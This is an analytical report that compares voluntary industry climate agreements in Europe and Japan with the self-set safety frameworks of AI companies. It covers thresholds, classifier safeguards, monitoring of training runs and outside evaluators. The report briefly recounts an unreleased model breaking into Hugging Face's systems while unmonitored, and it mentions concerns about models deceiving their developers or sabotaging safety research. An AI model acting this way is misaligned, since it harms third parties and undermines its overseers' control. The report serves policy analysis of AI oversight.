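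In April 1997 the European Parliament called for legal limits instead of an agreement, according to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). But ministers were open to an agreement, and an attempt at an EU energy tax had failed in 1992. In its commitment, ACEA, the European car manufacturers' association, said it assumed that, as long as it kept its promise, the promise was a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide.

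ACEA also accepted an indicative range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, which the Commission said it would use to judge whether a law was necessary. The range was lenient, because a steady decline from the new-car average of 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have reached about 158 in 2003. ACEA's members beat the range with an average of 162.5.

Then progress slowed. The figures in the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) imply that ACEA's average fell by 2.2 grams a year between 2000 and 2003, but by only 0.9 grams a year between 2003 and 2006. In 2006 the average was 159.7 grams, so the carmakers would have had to cut almost 10 grams a year to keep their promise.

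Technology was improving, but cars were also getting bigger and more powerful. Quandt reports that the EU mainly blamed German manufacturers. In 2007 Daimler's new cars averaged 180 grams of CO2 per kilometre and BMW's 170, and Volkswagen had cut its average by only 1.1% since 2000. Fiat and Peugeot Citroën were among the best performers. The target applied to ACEA as a whole, and official monitoring reports gave no figures for individual manufacturers, so a company faced few consequences for doing little. In *Carmakers could face legislation on climate*, published by the campaign group Transport & Environment, the group's Jos Dings complained that the commitment "fails to punish poor performance or reward progress".

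ACEA's spokesperson thought it was "too early to tell" whether the industry would reach its targets, according to DW's *EU Warns Carmakers Over Exhaust Emissions*. But in February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose a law.

The European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) states that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed". The carmakers had gone some way towards their target of 140 grams. The Commission's main evidence was that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012, although ACEA had never promised to meet that goal. The Commission also appealed to fairness. Between 1990 and 2004, carbon dioxide from road transport rose by 26% while the EU's total greenhouse gas emissions fell by almost 5%, so other industries would have to make up the difference if the EU was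 to keep its Kyoto commitment.

The Commission was right to doubt the carmakers. ACEA's average in 2008 was 152.3 grams, about 12 above the target. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers, whose deadline was a year later, came close with 142.6 and 141.8.

ACEA's average fell by 9.5 grams in the six years to 2006 and by 14.6 grams in the following three. It's hard to say how much the announcement of a law contributed to the faster progress. The Commission thought some manufacturers were already preparing for the new limits, but the financial crisis also changed what people bought, and several governments were paying drivers to scrap old cars.

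### What the car law required

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a target for average emissions from new cars of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, and 95 grams from 2020. The average covered 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015.

The biggest change was that each manufacturer became liable for its own average. Until 2018, the fine for each car sold was €5 for the first gram over the limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for every further gram. From 2019, it was €95 for every gram over the limit. A manufacturer that missed its limit by 12.3 grams, as ACEA missed its target in 2008, would have owed about €930 per car under the first scale and €1,170 under the second. The Commission also had to publish every manufacturer's result each year.

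The law included many concessions. Heavier cars got looser limits, which helped the makers of large cars. Manufacturers could pool their results, and each car that emitted less than 50 grams initially counted as 3.5 cars. Companies selling fewer than 10,000 cars a year in the EU could apply for their own target.

The first stage was also easy to meet. The Commission calculated that 65% of the new cars sold in 2009 already averaged less than 130 grams, so the industry as a whole had met the 2012 requirement three years early. In 1996, ministers had wanted an average of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. Evidently, a binding rule can also start out close to business as usual, although this one had a tougher second stage and a fine.

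### How EU trading overtook the German declaration

The EU adopted its emissions trading directive in 2003, largely to help meet its Kyoto commitment. From January 2005, large power stations and plants making goods such as steel, cement, glass and paper had to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. A company with too few allowances paid €40 for each uncovered tonne at first and €100 from 2008, and still had to hand over the missing allowances.

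The BDI opposed a compulsory scheme, arguing that its members had already promised large cuts in the November 2000 agreement and that an absolute cap would hold back growing companies and make them less competitive abroad. The first argument had some merit, because the German government had postponed regulation in return for those tougher targets. But the agreement was only between the German government and German industry, so the EU could still legislate.

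Germany did win some concessions. The directive let governments seek temporary exemptions until the end of 2007 for sites that faced equivalent limits, and it allowed companies to pool their allowances. The first German cap was also mild. After a public dispute between the environment and economy ministers, the government allowed the covered plants 503 million tonnes a year for 2005 to 2007, compared with the roughly 505 million a year they had emitted in 2000 to 2002.

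The declaration continued alongside the trading scheme, but by the end it was mainly a condition for a tax discount. From 2013, a new agreement tied that discount to yearly improvements in energy intensity.

In September 2004, the Evaluation Committee of Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, visited Germany, Britain and the Netherlands to ask how voluntary plans would fit with EU emissions trading. In its report, Keidanren (2005), the committee still wanted the voluntary plan to remain the foundation of climate policy for Japanese industry.

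### Japan's long path to a compulsory scheme

Japan came close to a trading law long before 2026. The Democratic Party of Japan won the 2009 election after promising emissions trading and a 25% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2020. In March 2010 its government sent parliament a climate bill that called for the design of a trading scheme within a year. The lower house passed the bill in May, but the prime minister resigned in June and the session ended before the upper house voted. Ministers shelved the trading scheme in December after strong opposition from business, and the bill lapsed in 2012.

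The original Keidanren plan also ended in fiscal 2012, and Japan declined to accept a Kyoto target for the following period. Keidanren nevertheless launched a successor in January 2013, the Commitment to a Low Carbon Society, with targets for 2020. In 2015 it added a second phase with targets for 2030. In 2021, after the government had pledged net-zero emissions by 2050, Keidanren turned the programme into its Carbon Neutral Action Plan.

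Keidanren's *Trajectory of Japanese Business Communities' Efforts to Counter Global Warming* (2016) argues that industries should set their own targets because they know most about their future output and the technology available to them. The Japanese government agreed for a long time, and its climate plans of 2008 and 2016 both gave voluntary action the central role in industry.

The change began in fiscal 2023 with another voluntary scheme, when Japan's economy ministry, METI, started a trial of emissions trading through a group of companies called the GX League. The trial was called GX-ETS (GX stands for "green transformation"). Companies decided whether to join and set their own targets. More than 700 took part, accounting for about 60% of Japan's emissions, according to METI. The ministry planned a full launch in fiscal 2026, with measures to make participation and target-setting fairer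 and more effective.

Japan's parliament amended the law in May 2025, and the compulsory phase began on 1 April 2026, according to *Japan transitions its GX-ETS to the mandatory phase* by ICAP, an international partnership of governments that run or plan carbon markets. The compulsory phase covers companies whose direct carbon dioxide emissions averaged at least 100,000 tonnes a year over fiscal 2023 to 2025. These 300 to 400 companies account for about 60% of Japan's emissions, or roughly 600 million tonnes a year according to the emissions trading association IETA (2026).

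The compulsory scheme therefore covers about the same share of emissions as the voluntary trial. The main difference is that large emitters can no longer leave or choose their own targets.

The scheme is lenient so far. Companies get their allowances for free, as Jiji Press' *Japan Emission Trading System Begins* (2026) reports, and can use carbon credits for up to 10% of their emissions. The government has set a price floor of 1,700 yen per tonne and a ceiling of 4,300 yen (about $11 and $27). RIETI's *Japanese Emissions Trading System Set to Launch* describes the new phase as backed by penalties. A company without enough allowances must pay 1.1 times the ceiling price for each missing tonne, or 4,730 yen at the current ceiling. A price at the ceiling would justify the cheaper of the two steel investments that Akimoto and colleagues costed, but cover only a third of the cost of the other.

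Climate Integrate (2026) objects that the scheme has no overall emissions target, so no one can predict how much it will contribute to Japan's national goal, but ICAP describes the scheme as having a "bottom-up absolute cap". Both descriptions can be correct, because the allowances given to individual companies add up to a limit, but the government did not start from a national total and divide it up. The scheme resembles Keidanren's plan in this respect, although the government now sets the efficiency benchmarks.

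Japan's mandatory scheme has little track record yet. Companies are spending the first year measuring and reporting their emissions while officials finish the market rules, and allowance trading starts only in autumn 2027, according to Eco-Business' *Japan sets 2026 price band for carbon market*. Soon after the launch, S&P Global found that covered companies had almost no demand for credits because they didn't yet know how many free allowances they would get or whether they could save them for later years. In October, *Watch Out for GX-ETS, Another Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Scheme*, by two directors at the auditing firm PwC Japan (Nakamura and Honda, 2026), advised companies to work out how to fit the scheme into their emissions accounting.

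### What triggered the change?

No single cause explains all three cases:

| Possible trigger | European cars | German industry | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible miss | Yes, though the Commission acted before the deadline | No | No |
| Outside obligation | Kyoto | EU law, prompted by Kyoto | Kyoto did not lead to a law; a national net-zero pledge came before one |
| Trade pressure | Little sign of it | Industry used it as an argument against trading | Plausible |
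| Change of government or officials | Possibly | Little sign of it | Led to the failed bill of 2010 |
| Better data | Partly | Little sign of it | Yes, from the trial |
| Industry wanted uniform rules | Shaped the law | No | Possibly |

An industry can miss a voluntary target without the government imposing binding rules, as happened in Switzerland. In 1996 Switzerland set a target of cutting the fuel consumption of new cars by 15% by 2001, and the government could impose binding rules if the industry fell short. Consumption fell by only 7.5%, but the government instead signed a new voluntary agreement with car importers in 2002. The importers promised that new cars would use 6.4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2008, but the actual figure was 7.14. According to Quandt, Switzerland adopted binding standards only in 2010, following the EU's example.

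Outside obligations look like the strongest cause of binding rules in Europe. The car law and the trading scheme both drew on the Kyoto Protocol, and Germany probably would not have capped emissions in 2005 without the EU, since its industries were meeting their targets. This explanation fits Japan poorly, because its attempt to pass a trading law failed while it had a binding Kyoto target and succeeded when it no longer had one. Japan's 2050 pledge may have mattered more, because halting the growth of emissions was not enough to meet a goal of eliminating them.

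Trade pressure is a plausible reason for Japan's move to binding rules. In January 2026 the EU began charging importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions from making them, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Japan's compulsory scheme started three months later. But exporters that get free allowances will have paid little for carbon in Japan, so for now the scheme does little to reduce the EU charge on their goods. The ministry said it set the price band early to encourage companies to invest before trading began. The government had also planned to borrow 20 trillion yen for green investment and repay it with revenue from carbon pricing, which gave it a financial reason to make companies pay eventually.

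Changes in leadership had mixed results. Quandt gives some credit for the car law to Catherine Day, a new head of the Commission's environment department who doubted that voluntary agreements worked. But carmakers' progress slowed at about the same time, so the Commission might have lost patience anyway. In Japan, the government that took office in 2009 failed to pass an emissions trading law. The Liberal Democratic Party, which returned to power in 2012, led the government that made trading compulsory.

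There is less evidence that industry wanted binding rules. ACEA worried that its efforts would put it at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, and the Commission obtained similar commitments from Japanese and Korean manufacturers. According to the preamble to the car law, EU-wide targets are also more predictable for manufacturers than separate national ones. This helps explain the law's form, but ACEA was still resisting legislation shortly before the Commission decided on it.

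### Did voluntary plans delay binding rules?

ACEA and German industry certainly made their voluntary agreements partly to delay binding rules. It is harder to establish whether those agreements changed when a law was introduced.

Twelve years passed between the European Parliament's call for limits on car emissions and the law of 2009. That gap is better read as an upper bound on how long ACEA's promise delayed a law than as an estimate, because a law also needed the support of national governments, which had shown little interest in one. When they did legislate, they settled for 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2015. In 1998 they might have passed a law weaker than ACEA's promise, or no law at all.

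Quandt is more confident, and concludes that the European and Swiss agreements "diluted and postponed" effective regulation. The European half of that study rests on documents and five interviews with officials, campaigners and an industry representative. These can show what people wanted, but not what would have happened without an agreement. The Swiss half is more persuasive because the government already had the power to regulate when importers missed the first target, and the second agreement gave them until 2008 to meet a new one.

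In Germany, the declaration probably delayed national measures but did little to delay EU emissions trading. Japan's compulsory national scheme came 29 years after the Keidanren plan, and official climate plans relied on the federation for much of that time. Opponents of the 2010 bill could point to the voluntary plan as an alternative, but they also had political influence. A government too weak to overrule industry would probably have struggled to pass a law even without the plan. In that case, as Lyon's argument would suggest, the plan was a symptom of the delay rather than its cause.

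### Did they prepare the ground?

The car commitment left behind a monitoring system that the car law "builds on", according to the law's preamble. The Commission proposed the system in 1998 to check the commitment using governments' data instead of the industry's, and the EU adopted it in 2000. The law also kept the idea of a fleet average, so manufacturers could still sell some inefficient cars if they sold enough efficient ones.

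This groundwork had limits. The test for measuring a car's emissions dated from 1993, five years before the commitment. The monitoring system also lacked results for each manufacturer, which a regulator needed most. In 2010 the Commission still couldn't use the system to work out how far individual companies were from their first legal limits.

The federations' factory plans did even less to prepare for regulation. A trading scheme needs verified emissions for each company or site, but the German and Japanese plans mostly produced totals for whole industries. In 2005, Keidanren's evaluators were still asking for industry figures to be checked against government statistics and for a database to support those checks. Japan's economy ministry already collected fuel data from thousands of large sites, but it did so under the energy conservation law rather than the voluntary plan.

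*Voluntary climate action isn't so voluntary anymore*, a Trellis opinion piece based on University of Oxford data from 37 jurisdictions, reports that governments strengthened climate rules 82 times in the latest policy cycle and weakened them 42 times. It also reports that governments increasingly copy criteria from voluntary standards, with corporate disclosure among the fastest-growing areas, though only a minority of the rules are as demanding as the best voluntary standards. This is decent evidence that voluntary standards influence what laws contain, but it doesn't show that they lead governments to pass laws sooner.

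The GX League is the best example of a voluntary scheme used as preparation for binding rules. The government designed it as a trial, giving companies three years to practise before a compulsory phase that the ministry had planned from the start. Keidanren, by contrast, offered its plan as an alternative to regulation and renewed it each time it ran out.

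## How do AI companies set, change and check their own thresholds?

AI companies choose their own thresholds, much as the German and Japanese industry associations chose their own targets. The companies also run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Outsiders can see more of this process than they could a year ago, but under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no outside evaluator can stop a release.

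The companies also revise these documents often. Many revisions have added reporting or outside review, but Anthropic, which was the first to promise to pause, has since made that promise conditional on what its rivals do.

### From a biological threshold to a safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19.

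The policy sets no test or passing score for either threshold. Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company can go ahead.

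At the lower threshold, the main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also promises access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set itself the goal in February 2026 of finding ways around the classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It built an automated system to do this and in October judged for itself that it had met the goal, almost three months early.

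At the higher threshold, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. It thinks any company with a model that crosses this threshold should be able to stop even well-funded groups from stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. That would probably require "SL4", the second-highest of the think tank RAND's five security levels. But Anthropic itself plans only to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, and to share policy ideas with governments.

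OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without human help. Staff start with automated tests and can follow up with slower ones, such as trials by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Models at both levels need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

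Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached the first level for biological and similar weapons if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a level, and internal bodies decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, requires stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. The analysis calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

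All these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so two careful teams could test the same model and disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The climate associations, by contrast, could calculate emissions per unit of output.

The companies have partly made up for this by sometimes treating a threshold as crossed when they couldn't rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do without the safeguards. None of the federation climate plans had anything similar.

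### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time, in this case to cyberattack capabilities. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical and described the safeguards for its release.

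The framework had not specified those safeguards in advance, so OpenAI had to set the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it. A critique of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that the sections on safeguards mostly did not say what level of assurance was required, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

In another incident that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This exposed a different weakness, since a framework that reserves its strictest precautions for the most dangerous models depends on the company knowing which models those are.

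Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI is also revising the framework itself, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

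### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

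By then Anthropic had loosened some of the rules around the promise. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and stopped specifying its tests in advance. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between the models it had tested and dangerous ones. Anthropic, which had just completed a round of tests three days late, argued that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably.

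In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that protects models above its lower biological threshold. The previous version required the standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, except for the most sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. This argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the standard.

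The biggest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

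In return, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports and a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Then in July Anthropic revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic decided not to count cases where automation greatly speeds up progress but other factors offset the speedup, because a steady overall pace gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

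The German declaration had a similar baseline problem. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but a chip shortage cut it back to its old rate, the tools would have had a large effect, but progress would look normal and would not cross this part of the threshold. Anthropic's choice makes sense if the main worry is how fast AI is improving, but it could hide how much the company already depends on its own models.

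Even so, Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold within months. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that by 10 November the company had changed "may imminently meet" to "has met" in its share-offering documents.

### What OpenAI and Google added and removed

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. In the 2025 version, the test is instead whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to judgment. The new version also gives more attention to models that might act against their developers' wishes inside the company, which is an improvement even according to the critique mentioned above.

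At the same time, OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from the risks it tracks, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements, has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and the revisions have mostly added material. Version 3.0 widened the range of risks, with a new capability level for harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 added a new kind of capability level. But it promises to involve outside parties only "where required or appropriate".

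### What if a rival is less careful?

Under a clause added in its 2025 revision, OpenAI may lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

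The argument for this clause is that safeguards do less good once the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an OpenAI model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by 2 percentage points if it were the only such model, but by 0.1 points if a rival had already released something similar. In the second case, OpenAI's safeguards would prevent a twentieth as much harm at the same cost.

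But every company can do this calculation. Each latecomer would find that its own model added little risk, even though the industry together had raised the risk by more than 2 points. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival helps, but being slightly better than the least careful company is not a high standard. OpenAI also decides whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic's policy deals with rivals in more detail. Once it has a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it promises to delay development if necessary in two situations:

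- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and its precautions are weak or unknown, which is probably the most common situation in a close race. Anthropic still promises to "strongly consider" pausing in that case. It does sometimes hold models back, as in November 2026, when it delayed a release by six weeks because its classifiers were not yet good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

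Google took a similar position in February 2025, when it warned that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did too. All three companies have therefore made at least some of their promises conditional on what their competitors do. In Dawson and Segerson's model of voluntary agreements, some firms carry out the agreement while others free-ride. These three companies have adopted frameworks but reserved the right to do less if others free-ride. GovAI sees a risk that Anthropic's rewrite will lead other companies to weaken their frameworks too.

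### How the frameworks score

The most detailed grading comes from the non-profit SaferAI. Its *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' documents in December 2025 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already found among them would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall without new ideas. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, defined a capability threshold for pausing development, or adopted a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

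These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. SaferAI cautions that the field is young, and nuclear engineers had decades of accidents and operating data to learn from. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions that SaferAI graded. Anthropic's new version would probably score higher on reporting and lower on pausing.

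### Who can check a company, and what can they do?

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Full Risk Reports and staff criticism | Block a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals; otherwise they hear about the decision afterwards |
| OpenAI's board | Reports it requests from management | Reverse a decision |
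| Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Nearly everything in the sections they review | Publish criticism |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, systems and staff inside the company | Publish findings, subject to confidentiality rules |
| Government institutes | Mostly what companies agree to show them | Advise and warn |

Boards have the most power, but they depend on what their own staff tell them, and it isn't always clear who those staff are. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

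Published reports let outsiders follow a company's reasoning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the danger that its models might act against the company's wishes. It also lists recent changes to the thresholds and includes a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. That review may catch errors, but it is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

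Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic has to commission a full one only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and its public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk for themselves. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they are allowed to publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes. However, they receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, at about the same time as the board. They then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the decision it concerns.

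Anthropic also promises an outside check, about once a year, on whether it followed its own procedures. The check excludes "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that every report appeared on time without judging whether the models were safe. Similarly, RWI's monitoring in Germany could confirm that an industry had met its target but not that the target had any effect.

Embedded evaluators are the newest check. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, with rules covering on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Keidanren's Evaluation Committee never had this kind of access and worked from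 the associations' own submissions and interviews. But the AI companies still choose the evaluators and agree the terms with them, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles for a law on frontier AI. Amodei also suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is necessary. The center would need new legislation to do so.

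### Should companies share a yardstick?

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants to use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit.

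Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, each next "token", which may be part of a word). If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. The measure is attractive because it takes little computation and gives a single number that changes gradually as models improve. Companies could also compute it on the same text, but they would need to correct for differences in how their models split words into tokens.

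Perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, so companies could game a limit based on it. Such a limit could also push them to use more reinforcement learning.

The push towards reinforcement learning seems the more serious problem. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models without their perplexity changing, just as an industry could meet an intensity target while its total emissions rose. The limit might even encourage the type of training that OpenAI paused for two weeks in August because of safety concerns.

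OpenAI's plan to combine perplexity with other tests partly answers this, but those tests would have to detect the gains that perplexity misses, and companies would have to agree on them too. Amodei has suggested a different limit, on the computing power companies use for AI research. This would be harder to game through the choice of training method, but it would miss improvements that let a company do more with the same chips. Amodei prefers pausing the training of new models until they have matching safeguards, because this would reward companies for making their technology safer.

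OpenAI has suggested a common indicator, whereas the climate associations each picked their own. But it has not yet proposed a level for the first limit or explained how a company would show that it was ready to pass that limit.

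## Have safety frameworks made AI companies do more than they would have done anyway?

Safety frameworks have probably made AI companies do somewhat more than they would have done anyway, mainly by getting them to introduce safeguards against biological weapons sooner. The evidence is weak, because most of it comes from the companies themselves and much of what they did also made business sense.

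There are three separate questions here: did the company keep its promise, did keeping it require any sacrifice, and would the company have done the same without the promise? The German declaration showed that an industry can keep its promise in full without doing anything extra.

### How well did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The most systematic evidence on the first question concerns eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, shortly before the first safety framework appeared, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

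*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point if the researchers found a document it had published by the end of 2024 showing it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

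The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies did best on watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. But many got these points automatically because they don't make image or audio models. The eight that do averaged 84%.

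The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which is listed in the introduction as having no points but scores 100% in the results table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies got no points.

A company can score low without having broken its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

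High scores aren't evidence that the commitments had an effect, either. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their products can do. The automated search also covered actions from the start of 2023, six months before any company signed. Wang and colleagues suspect the first signatories scored higher because the commitments suited how those companies already worked. They recommend that companies report regularly, partly to find out whether the commitments changed anything.

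### Late reports and disputed safeguards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke Google's promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models. TIME reported that Google added a 17-page document with test results on 28 April, more than a month after the release. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

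The campaign group PauseAI argued that Google had also violated the Seoul commitments, because it wouldn't say whether any government had tested the model. A group of British lawmakers took up the complaint in August. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research. But it gave the institute access only after the release.

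The complaint about lateness is hard to prove because the White House promise set no deadline. According to Fortune (2025), the lawmakers asked Google to define clearly what counts as deployment. Still, a safety report published a month after a model's release can't help outsiders judge beforehand whether the company should release it.

Meta and OpenAI also faced criticism. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. The argument is reasonable, since a weaker model probably adds little risk, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which of its models need a report.

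Later disputes were about safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattack capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its framework required to stop the model itself from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

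OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. But it said it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect tests. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear.

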